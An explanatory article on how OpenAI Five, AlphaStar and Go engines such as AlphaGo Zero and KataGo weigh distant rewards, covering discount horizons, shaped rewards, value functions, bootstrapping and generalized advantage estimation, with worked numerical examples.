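# Long discount horizons in game-playing agents: OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Go engines

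## How a learning agent weighs the future, and the three games

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the Go engines that followed AlphaGo are programs that learned to play competitive games better than nearly all human players. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal of success. In all three games, a player may have to give something up for a gain that comes minutes or hundreds of moves later. Researchers have therefore used the programs to test how well a learning system can account for distant consequences.

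DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a world champion at Go in 2016. Later Go engines, including DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source KataGo, learned without the human game records that AlphaGo started from. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 from June 2018 to April 2019. On April 13, 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft II. It beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, and a later version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

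### The three games

Two teams of five play Dota 2. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger, so a team can accept a weak start in exchange for strength later. A match lasts about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, for about 20,000 decisions in a match. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings and has to infer what the opponents are doing elsewhere. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items.

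StarCraft II usually sets one player against another. Each begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, technology and an army. A player who loses every building loses the match. Vinyals and colleagues put a typical game at about ten minutes, with tens of thousands of time-steps and thousands of actions. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, but AlphaStar chose when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so ten minutes hold some 13,000 game steps and roughly 1,600 decisions. Matches can last up to an hour, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the program. Players see only the enemy units that their own units can see, so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building.

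In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see everything. Go has no fixed pace, so the natural unit of time is the move, and OpenAI counted about 150 of them in a game. That is far fewer than the 20,000 in Dota 2, but the two counts are not directly comparable. In its first long post on OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) observed that almost every move in Go is strategic, while most single actions in Dota 2 matter little and a few affect the whole match. A program that learns Dota 2 from results has to work out which actions mattered.

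Unlike the video games, Go has simple rules and no hidden information, so a Go engine can search before each move by simulating possible continuations and comparing where they lead. AlphaGo did this with Monte Carlo tree search. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not search, so any ability to account for the future had to come from training their networks beforehand.

### Policy, reward, episode and return

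A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It takes in what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each available action. Training changes these probabilities. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. If a hero is badly wounded beside an enemy tower, the policy might give 90% to retreating, 6% to attacking, and the rest to other actions.

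A reward is a number that the training system assigns to a step of play, under rules the developers choose. A Dota 2 agent might be rewarded only for winning the match, say with 5 points, or it might also receive smaller amounts along the way, such as 3 points for destroying a tower. An episode is one complete run of the task, here a full match, and no gold or damage carries over to the next.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. If an agent earns 3 points for destroying a tower at minute 22 and 5 for winning at minute 40, its return is 8 from minute 20 and 5 from minute 30. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

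Most systems shrink later rewards before adding them. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. With r₀ for the reward that the current action brings at once, r₁ for the next, and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Changing the discount factor γ can change which action is better, even when the rewards stay the same. For example, a hero might choose between collecting gold worth 1 point now and joining an attack that will bring 3 points in three minutes, which is 1,350 steps at OpenAI Five's pace. At γ = 0.998, the later reward keeps about 7% of its weight, so the attack is worth 0.2 points and the gold is the better choice. At γ = 0.9997, the later reward keeps about 67%, so the attack is worth 2.0 points and is the better choice.

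Without discounting, the sum of rewards in a task that never ends can grow without limit. A match does end, so γ = 1 is possible, but it makes learning noisier because a reward half an hour away depends on thousands of other actions by both sides as well as the one being evaluated. If victory were the only reward, discounting would also give an agent reason to prefer a win at minute 25 to an equally certain win at minute 45.

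### Half-life and discount horizon

Since γ applies per step, it is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.998 reduces the weight of a reward 150 steps away to about 74%, and 150 steps can be a whole game of Go but only 20 seconds of Dota 2. Researchers therefore convert γ into time, using two methods that give different numbers.

The half-life is the delay at which discounting has cut a reward's weight to one half. It follows from solving γᵏ = 0.5 for the number of steps k:

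half-life = step length × ln 0.5 / ln γ

The discount horizon, H, comes from adding up all the weights. The series 1 + γ + γ² + … has the sum 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the step length turns this into time:

H = step length / (1 − γ)

If an agent earned the same reward on every step forever, its discounted return would equal the undiscounted sum of its rewards over the first H seconds. A reward H seconds away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Rewards beyond H still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with delay. When γ is close to 1, the half-life, the delay at which a reward's weight falls by half, is about 0.69 times H.

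With OpenAI's step of 0.133 seconds, γ = 0.998 gives a half-life of 346 steps, or 46 seconds, and an H of 500 steps, or about 67 seconds. For γ = 0.9997, the half-life is 2,310 steps, about 5 minutes, and H is 3,333 steps, about 7.4 minutes. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. OpenAI's post gives half-lives and Berner and colleagues give H, so the post's "five minutes" is not directly comparable with the paper's figures in minutes.

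Both measures are short compared with a Dota 2 match. Even at γ = 0.9997, a victory 45 minutes away carries about 0.2% of the weight of an immediate reward. The measures describe the agent's objective, meaning how much a distant reward would count if the agent could bring it about, rather than what the agent has learned. Learning to connect an action with a result several minutes later is the problem of credit assignment, and Berner and colleagues use H only as a proxy for an agent's ability to solve it.

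### Value functions and bootstrapping

A value function is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from its current situation, given how it plays. Engineers usually implement it as a separate neural network, called a value network, or as an extra output of the policy network. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, with no discounting and no draws, the estimate gives the chance of winning directly, so a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance.

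The value function matters because rewards are rare and situations change constantly. When a StarCraft II player loses half of her workers at minute three, the match continues, but her chances of winning fall and an accurate value function drops at once. A training system can then lower the probability of the actions that led to the drop, without waiting for the defeat that may follow at minute ten. OpenAI Five's training used a refinement of this idea called generalized advantage estimation, which scores an action by summing the unexpected changes in estimated value that follow it, giving less weight to later ones.

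The value function itself has to come from somewhere. One way is to play each match to the end and record the outcome. Another is bootstrapping, which trains an estimate on a later estimate. After each step the system moves its estimate V for the earlier situation a little way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the situation that followed:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γV(next) − V(now)]

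Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the agent's estimate for an even-looking StarCraft II position is 0, and after it destroys an enemy base, its estimate for the new position is 0.5. With α = 0.1, no reward and no discounting, the first estimate rises to 0.05. Over many matches, these updates spread information about how games end from the final moments to the middle and then to the opening.

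Bootstrapping can also make better use of limited experience. Suppose an agent has a record of eight matches that all passed through the same mid-game position, and it won six of them. One of the two losses reached that position through an opening that appears in no other match. An agent that learned only from final results would judge the opening by that one loss and give it no chance of winning. An agent that bootstraps would judge the opening by the position it led to, which draws on all eight matches, and estimate a 75% chance of winning.

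That estimate is right only if the mid-game position is the same however the players reached it. In Go it nearly always is, because the board shows everything. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two moments can look alike on the visible part of the map but differ in the hidden parts, and earlier events in the match may be the only clue to the difference. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both contained a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. A bootstrapped estimate also inherits the errors of the later estimate it is based on, and those errors are large early in training.

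The matches came mostly from self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the games remain useful for training from beginner to expert level. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, because an agent that plays only its current self can settle into a narrow style. Vinyals and colleagues describe a related problem in StarCraft II, where strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A, so plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. They replaced it with a league of many agents, some of them trained to find weaknesses in the others. The value function also learns from games against these opponents, so its estimates may be wrong against a very different one.

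### Why long matches seemed to need new methods

When OpenAI began its project, many researchers doubted that these tools would be enough for a game of 20,000 steps. One reason was that credit for a single result at the end has to be divided among thousands of decisions. Exploration was another problem, because an agent that tries random actions will hardly ever find a long plan in which every part has to work. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts to build aircraft make its results worse, and it will almost never happen to take the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile.

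Many expected the remedy to be hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses a sub-task, such as "take the northern tower", and a low-level policy carries it out over many steps. If the high-level policy chose once every 30 seconds, a 45-minute match would contain 90 such choices instead of 20,000, and credit for the result would have to pass back through far fewer decisions. This expectation shaped actual designs. *TStarBots* (2018) describes another team's StarCraft II programs, built to beat the game's built-in opponents. The team expected one of its designs to need complex hierarchical learning methods, so it wrote that design's controller as hand-made rules instead.

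Earlier work gave some grounds for the caution. OpenAI compared half-lives across papers. The longest was 0.5 seconds in the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used to train its Dota 2 agent. It was 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari video games, and 46 seconds in *Observe and Look Further*. OpenAI Five's half-life of five minutes was about 600 times the first figure and six or seven times the last. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the general belief that new methods were needed, and had not expected the results it got from a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm without hierarchy. At that time, OpenAI Five had beaten amateur teams and won some games against semi-professionals. It beat OG ten months later.

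This is less surprising, however, given that people supplied some of the long-range structure that a hierarchy would have had to learn. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought items and learned abilities. AlphaStar chose its own buildings, but it began by imitating human players, and in part of its later training it received a reward for following build orders taken from human games. Item purchases and build orders are among the decisions whose effects take longest to appear.

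## What the agents were trained to value

The developers also chose what to reward these agents for and how much distant rewards would count. OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agents for gold, experience and destroyed buildings as well as for winning, and discounted all of these rewards. DeepMind trained AlphaStar and AlphaGo mainly on who won, without a discount. These choices determine which ways of playing earn more reward, regardless of how well the agent learns them.

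### OpenAI Five's discount horizon

OpenAI used the name OpenAI Five for agents from two separate training runs with different discount horizons. The post in which OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 describes an agent as of June 6, 2018. The agent that beat OG came from a run that, according to Berner and colleagues, started on June 30, 2018, five days after the post appeared. OpenAI's April 2019 post also dates the start of the winning agent's continuous training to June 2018.

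In the longer run, OpenAI raised the discount horizon H from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes), which meant raising γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. In the earlier run, the horizon had risen from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes. Berner and colleagues label this setting "GAE horizon", but they compute it from γ with the formula for H. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) has a separate setting, λ, which stayed at 0.95 throughout.

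Lengthening the horizon H increases the weight of distant rewards much more than that of near ones. Raising H from 60 to 840 seconds, a factor of 14, multiplies the weight of a reward 45 minutes away by more than a billion billion.

| Discount horizon H | γ per step | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 0.00005 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
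| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 2.1 minutes | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 4.2 minutes | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.49 | 0.04 |

At H = 60 seconds, a victory has more than 1% of its weight only in the four and a half minutes before it happens. For the first 40 minutes of a 45-minute match, the reward for winning therefore contributed almost nothing to the objective, and the agent had to learn what to do in that period from rewards for smaller achievements. At H = 840 seconds, a victory keeps more than 1% of its weight for over an hour, which is longer than an average match.

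A short horizon makes sense early in training, when an agent's nearly random play makes distant rewards even noisier. Berner and colleagues expected highly skilled agents, but not agents starting from scratch, to plan over long horizons.

Berner and colleagues date 15 changes to the agent or the game during the ten-month run, including new versions of Dota 2 and a doubling of the recurrent network, but they do not say when OpenAI lengthened the horizon. They describe such transitions as usually linear over one to three days, which leaves open whether H went from 60 to 840 seconds in a single climb or in several stages, months apart. They also adjusted settings whenever improvement stalled, and reversed some of the adjustments. As a result, we cannot match the horizon to the agent's growing skill, or tell which horizon was in force when OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International, the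 annual Dota 2 championship, in August 2018.

OpenAI trained the second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment, starting on May 18, 2019, and changed only four settings during the run. It raised the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds about 20 days into training, when Rerun had a TrueSkill rating of 232. On OpenAI's scale, a randomly acting agent was rated 0 and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. OpenAI planned to raise the horizon again, to 840 seconds, but ended the run before doing so because Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues give both June 12 and July 12, 2019, as the end date, and the July date fits their statement that the run took two months.

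### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

OpenAI wanted an agent that wins, but it gave rewards for much more than winning. A shaped reward is a reward for an intermediate gain, such as gold or a tower, added to the reward for the final goal. Berner and colleagues chose the list once, at the start of the project, from team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are its main entries:

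| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | 5 for its full health | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero who gains it |
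| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 for a full health bar | The hero concerned |

Destroying a barracks earns a larger reward than winning the game, and so does a hero's gold once it passes 833 units. Killing an enemy hero has a reward of −0.6, which only partly offsets the reward for the gold and experience the kill brings. The health reward is steeper near death, so a hero loses 0.56 points in falling from full health to half and 1.44 points in falling from half to zero.

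One well-known form of reward shaping adds extra rewards that are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. The developers assign every situation a score, and after each step the agent receives the discounted new score minus the old one. An agent that reaches a better situation and then falls back therefore ends up with nothing extra. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this idea but note that the guarantee does not hold for their rewards. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold.

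The agent's training signal could therefore differ from its chance of winning, and OpenAI found one case where it did. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. Without further training, the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same with and without it. The gap is small, and the parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment, but the case shows that two agents can earn nearly equal rewards and still differ in how often they win.

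### Three adjustments to the reward

The raw rewards were adjusted before training. One adjustment, a zero-sum correction, subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. When a team destroys a tower worth 3, each of its heroes gains 3 and each defender loses 3, so defending a tower is worth as much as attacking one. Likewise, each hero on the losing team loses 5 when the other team wins. The correction also removes an incentive in self-play for both teams to gather gold peacefully in separate corners of the map, because their rewards cancel out if they gather it at the same rate.

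A second calculation dealt with the growing strength of the heroes. A hero who struggles to kill one weak unit at the start of a match can often kill many at a stroke by the end, so late play generates far more gold and experience. Left alone, training would concentrate on the late game. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the match began. A tower worth 3 at the start pays 1.8 at minute 10, 1.08 at minute 20 and 0.39 at minute 40. Victory always pays 5.

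This factor also shortens the horizon for shaped rewards, because it makes a later reward smaller than an equal earlier one. Multiplying rewards by 0.6 every ten minutes is equivalent to a discount horizon of about 1,175 seconds. Combined with an H of 840 seconds, it gives an effective horizon of about 490 seconds, or eight minutes, for weighing one shaped reward against another. The reward for winning keeps the full 840-second horizon. At the end of the run, the objective therefore gave distant victories somewhat more priority over distant towers and gold than the table of weights suggests.

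Team spirit, the remaining adjustment, controls how far the five heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. Suppose one hero gains 400 gold, worth 2.4 points, while the others earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 1.82 and each teammate 0.14. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.48. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over the ten-month run, and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Rerun. A low value early on gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, while a high value later matches the real aim, which is for the team to win.

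OpenAI also used the reward to discourage one short-sighted habit. At one stage, all five agents tended to move together along a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. In training games, OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. This immediate penalty was meant to offset the long-term loss, although Berner and colleagues later found that the agents may not have needed it.

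### An example: gold or a tower

To see how the horizon and the reward work together, suppose a hero has two ways to spend the next 90 seconds. It can farm (kill weak computer-controlled units for gold) and collect 400 gold at a steady rate, or it can join an attack on a tower worth 3 points, which will fall at the end of the 90 seconds. For simplicity, assume that the hero succeeds either way, that the whole tower reward arrives when the tower falls, that team spirit is zero, and that the match has just begun.

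The gold is worth 400 × 0.006 = 2.4 points in total, and the tower is worth 3, so without discounting the tower is the better choice. With discounting, the steady stream of gold has an advantage because most of it arrives earlier. Over times much longer than a step, the weight of a reward t seconds away is very close to e^(−t/H), where e is about 2.718. The two values are then

farming: 2.4 × (H/90) × (1 − e^(−90/H))

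tower: 3 × e^(−90/H)

At H = 60 seconds, farming is worth 1.24 and the tower 0.67, but at H = 840 seconds, farming is worth 2.28 and the tower 2.69. The two are worth the same at about 210 seconds. At Rerun's first setting of 180 seconds, farming would still be slightly better (1.89 against 1.82 for the tower), and at its later setting of 360 seconds, the tower would be better (2.34 against 2.12 for farming). The time factor of 0.6 per ten minutes lowers the tower's value slightly more than the gold's, but it does not reverse the choice at 840 seconds.

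Team spirit can reverse it without any change in the horizon. Gold goes to the hero who gains it, while every hero on the team receives the full reward for a tower. At a team spirit of 1, a lone farmer keeps only a fifth of the 2.4 points. Even at H = 60 seconds, farming is then worth just 0.25 to that hero, against 0.67 for the tower. The switch comes at a team spirit of about 0.58. (If all five heroes farm at once and each gains 400 gold, the average is 2.4 again and the original comparison returns.)

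In its June 2018 post, OpenAI observed that its agent gave up gold from farming to group up and attack towers, a common professional strategy. It took this as evidence that the system was optimizing over a long horizon. However, OpenAI had also raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during that run, and the agents were rewarded directly for towers. An agent with a one-minute horizon and high team spirit could show the same preference. The observation fits a long horizon, but it does not separate the effect of the horizon from that of the other parts of the objective.

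### AlphaStar's reward

AlphaStar's main reward was much simpler. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, at the end of the match and "without a discount to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". In a match that AlphaStar wins, the return is therefore 1 at every moment. Under this reward, losing an army matters only if it lowers the chance of winning.

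This design makes the reward match the goal exactly, but it gives the agent very little to learn from. Vinyals and colleagues made up for this with human data. They summarized the player's strategy in each of 971,000 recorded human matches and called the summary z. It contained the build order (the first 20 units and buildings, in the order the player made them) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the match.

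In part of the training, the agent received a z drawn at random from this collection, along with pseudo-rewards for following it. Pseudo-rewards are given for something other than the real goal, to help learning. One depended on the edit distance between the human player's build order and the agent's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the human player built a barracks, a refinery and a factory, and the agent left out the refinery, the distance would be 1. Another counted the entries that differed between their lists of units, buildings, effects and upgrades.

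Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25% and had its own value function, so different kinds of success were estimated separately. If the agent is faithfully following a human strategy that is about to lose, for example, the estimated win-loss return should be low, while the estimated reward for following the strategy should be high. Training combined the updates for the different rewards in a weighted sum.

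The pseudo-rewards give the agent earlier feedback on its build orders. The agent may not find out whether an early factory was a good idea until the match ends, but it can learn at once whether a successful kind of human player would have built one. The pseudo-rewards also kept many strategies in use during training, including ones that the agent was not yet skilled enough to make work.

Vinyals and colleagues added a further term to AlphaStar's objective, which penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the original network trained to imitate human play. An unusual move therefore had to raise the chance of winning by enough to outweigh the penalty. In the ranked matches against people, the agents played without a z and chose their strategies freely, but the habits formed under these terms remained in the network. AlphaStar's undiscounted reward for winning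 thus only partly explains how it played.

### What the Go value networks learned to predict

Go engines use a value network to evaluate positions that their search reaches but does not play out to the end. The network's training target therefore largely determines what the engine plays for.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the winner of a game from a single position, with a target of +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on complete games tended to memorize how those games had ended. DeepMind therefore used about 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

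AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, used one network to suggest moves and to estimate the result. It played against itself, searching before each move, and at the end every position in the game received the final result as its label. If Black won after 150 moves, every position with Black to move was labelled +1 and every position with White to move −1, whether it came at move 5 or move 145. Training then reduced the squared error

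(z − v)²

where z is the label (unrelated to AlphaStar's z) and v is the network's estimate.

This calculation uses no discount, so a result 140 moves away counts as much as one five moves away. The label for an early position is noisy, but minimizing the squared error averages out the noise, which takes many games. If Black wins 60% of the games that pass through similar positions, the estimate with the smallest error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

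KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, gets more information from each game than AlphaGo Zero. Both networks predict the winner, but KataGo's also predicts the final margin in points and which player will own each spot on the board at the end. The margin target distinguishes a loss by half a point from a loss by 60 points, which have the same label in AlphaGo Zero. The ownership target links the result to places on the board, so the network can learn that a game was decided by a group of stones in one corner rather than by the opening as a whole.

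Later versions of KataGo added shorter-term targets. The network learns to predict weighted averages of the search's evaluations over the following moves, some covering a few moves and others several dozen. These targets are less noisy than the final result because fewer moves separate them from the position. Training on them is close to bootstrapping, but KataGo also keeps the final result as a target, so errors in the search's evaluations cannot spread through training unchecked.

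Margin also affects how KataGo plays. Its search maximizes the chance of winning plus a small bonus for points, so between two moves that are equally likely to win, it will usually pick the one with the larger expected margin.

### What the objectives favour

| Agent | Main reward or value target | Discount | Other parts of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, run described in June 2018 | Winning and shaped rewards | H raised from about 67 to 444 seconds | Team spirit raised from 0 to 1 |
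| OpenAI Five, ten-month run | Winning and shaped rewards | H raised from 60 to 840 seconds | Team spirit raised from 0.3 to 1 |
| Rerun | Winning and shaped rewards | H raised from 180 to 360 seconds | Team spirit raised from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| AlphaStar | Win, draw or loss | None on the result | Pseudo-rewards for human strategies; penalty for departing from imitated play |
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | Win or loss | None | None in the value target |
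| KataGo | Win or loss | None | Final margin, ownership and shorter-term evaluations |

Discounting makes an early win better than a late one, and a late loss better than an early one. An agent can therefore increase its discounted return by accepting a lower chance of winning. Suppose that the only rewards are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that H is 840 seconds, and that a team is ahead. An immediate attack would end the match in five minutes with an 80% chance of winning, and a patient approach would end it in 15 minutes with a 90% chance. With discounting, the attack is worth (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.70 = 0.42 and patience is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.34 = 0.27, so the attack is better, although patience would be better without discounting.

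For a team that is behind, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Suppose a desperate attack would end the match in five minutes with a 20% chance of winning, while defending would make it last 15 minutes with a 10% chance. The attack has a discounted value of −0.42 and defending has a value of −0.27, so the discounted objective favors defending even though it halves the chance of winning. Longer horizons reduce both effects, which is a reason to raise H even in an agent that already plans well.

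OpenAI Five's shaped rewards could make it worthwhile to postpone a victory. Suppose that at minute 20, with H at 840 seconds, a team can win at once or equally surely a minute later, and that each of its heroes would gain 500 more gold than the opponents by waiting. The extra gold is worth about 1 point to each hero after the time factor and the discount. The delay lowers the value of the rewards for winning and for destroying the ancient by about 0.55 points, so the objective favours waiting. At minute 40, the same gold is worth only 0.38 points and the delay loses 0.42, so the objective favours finishing. With H at 60 seconds, the delay at minute 20 would lose over 4 points, far more than any likely gain in gold. A longer horizon brings the objective closer to winning by giving a distant victory more weight, but it also weakens the incentive to end a won match.

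An undiscounted reward for winning has none of these effects. A win or loss counts the same for AlphaStar at minute 8 as at minute 50, so a slower plan is better whenever it raises the chance of winning, even slightly. Plans that win equally often also have the same value, whatever their length or margin. AlphaGo gets the same reward for winning by half a point as by 30, so when it is ahead, it has no reason to avoid a move that gives up points without risking the win. KataGo's small reward for points removes much of this indifference to margin, but its objective is then no longer purely about winning.

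## How short training segments taught consequences minutes away

OpenAI Five's discount horizon H reached 14 minutes, but its training system never worked on more than 34 seconds of a match at once. The machines playing the training matches sent their data in 256-step segments while each match was still running. The optimizer, which adjusts the network, then worked on 16-step samples. OpenAI kept the segment and sample lengths fixed while it raised the horizon.

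| Unit | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Sample | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Training segment | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Discount horizon at the end of the run | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Typical match | 20,000 | 45 minutes |

The optimizer therefore often learned from an action before its consequences had occurred, so the value function had to estimate the later rewards.

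### Why OpenAI did not train on whole matches

Early in the project, OpenAI waited for matches to finish before sending their data to the optimizer. Its machines ran the game at about half speed so that they could run more than twice as many matches in parallel, and one match could take up to two hours. By the time the data reached the optimizer, they could be several hours old, and the network had gone through thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues found that gradients computed from such data were often "useless or destructive". A gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters, and these gradients described how to improve an outdated version of the agent.

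With 256-step segments, the machines sent data about once a minute. Berner and colleagues measured the age of data by counting how many new versions of the network the optimizer had published since the agent played. In small experiments covering roughly the first week of training, a delay of about eight versions, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. A policy changes quickly at the start of training, so old data may do less harm later, but these experiments did not test that.

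The 16-step samples did limit how well OpenAI Five could learn what to remember. Its recurrent network carried its memory through the whole match, but training it to store the right information means tracing each error back through the steps that led to it. Doing this through thousands of steps takes a great deal of computation, so OpenAI stopped after 16, or about two seconds of play. If an enemy hero disappears into the forest and attacks ten seconds later, the optimizer cannot trace an error caused by forgetting the hero back to the moment the hero disappeared. The network can still remember things for longer than two seconds, but only if the ways of storing information that it learns over two seconds also work over longer periods.

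### Scoring an action by the surprises that follow

OpenAI Five learned which actions to repeat through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for training simulated robots. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats what the policy usually achieves from the same situation. GAE builds an estimate of it from one-step surprises:

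δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step and V is the value estimate. If V is 2.0 and the agent then receives a reward of 0.1 and reaches a situation with a discounted value of 2.3, δ is 0.4, meaning the step went 0.4 points better than the value function had predicted.

A single surprise depends heavily on V being right. The alternative is to add up the real rewards for some number of steps and use V only for what comes after them. With more steps, the score depends less on V, but it picks up more noise from everything else that happens in between. GAE averages the scores for all these lengths, giving less weight to the longer ones, and the average simplifies to

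A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + (γλ)³δ₃ + …

where δ₀ is the surprise that follows the action at once, δ₁ the next one, and so on. The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first surprise counts. At λ = 1, the sum becomes the actual discounted return minus V(now), so an error in V no longer distorts what the policy learns on average, but the noise is at its greatest.

OpenAI used λ = 0.95. With the final discount factor γ of 0.99984, γλ is about 0.9498, and the weights fade quickly:

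| Steps after the action | Game time | Weight of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 seconds | 0.95 |
| 20 | 2.7 seconds | 0.36 |
| 60 | 8 seconds | 0.05 |
| 100 | 13 seconds | 0.006 |
| 256 | 34 seconds | 0.000002 |
| 675 | 90 seconds | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

The weights add up to about 20, so the sum covers roughly 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. For an action at the start of a segment, a surprise at the end has a weight of about two in a million, so cutting the sum off there barely changes it. The cutoff affects actions in the last 20 steps more, because fewer surprises are left to add, but those steps make up only 8% of the segment.

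Raising the horizon hardly changed the total of the weights, which is 19.2 at H = 60 seconds and 19.9 at H = 840 seconds. The longer horizon changed what V was supposed to estimate, but the sum of surprises still reached only a few seconds ahead. Nearly all credit for anything more than about ten seconds away therefore had to reach the policy through V.

Schulman and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. They show that if V is exactly right for the current policy, the surprises after the first one average zero. Once the action has moved the agent into a new situation, events go on average as V predicts, so the action's entire delayed effect appears in the first surprise, however far away the rewards are. A segment of one step would then be enough. In practice V is only approximately right, and the next 20 or so surprises correct part of its error.

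### One decision and a payoff 90 seconds later

Suppose a hero leaves its lane to join four teammates, and 90 seconds later the team destroys a tower worth 3 points to each of them. The payoff comes 675 steps after the decision. If the hero decides at step 50 of one segment, the tower falls two segments later, after the optimizer has received the segment containing the decision.

Berner and colleagues trained a small network to predict the winner under the same constraint. If the match ended within a segment, they labelled every step of that segment with the result. Otherwise they labelled every step with the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. They say they trained this predictor "in a similar fashion" to a value function, and the same rule shows how the value of the tower can be passed back to the decision.

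For simplicity, this example assumes that the attack always succeeds, that there are no other rewards and no discounting, and that each match moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards its label. All estimates start at 0. Only the third segment contains the reward, so only its estimate rises in the first match. In the second match, the second segment ends in a situation with an estimate of 0.6, so its estimate starts to rise too. The first segment's estimate starts to rise in the third match.

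| Matches with the attack | Estimate in the third segment | Estimate in the second segment | Estimate in the first segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 1.87 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 2.97 | 2.79 | 2.38 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.87 |

Suppose that staying in the lane is worth 1.5 points. After five matches, a hero that leaves to join the attack moves from a situation valued at 1.5 to one valued at 0.17. The surprise is about −1.3, so training makes the decision less likely, even though it is the better one. The estimate for the attack passes 1.5 only after the fourteenth match. After 20 matches the surprise is about +0.9, and training makes the decision more likely. The hero's first step out of the lane barely changes the situation, so V rises gradually over several seconds of walking, and the 20-step sum adds up the increases.

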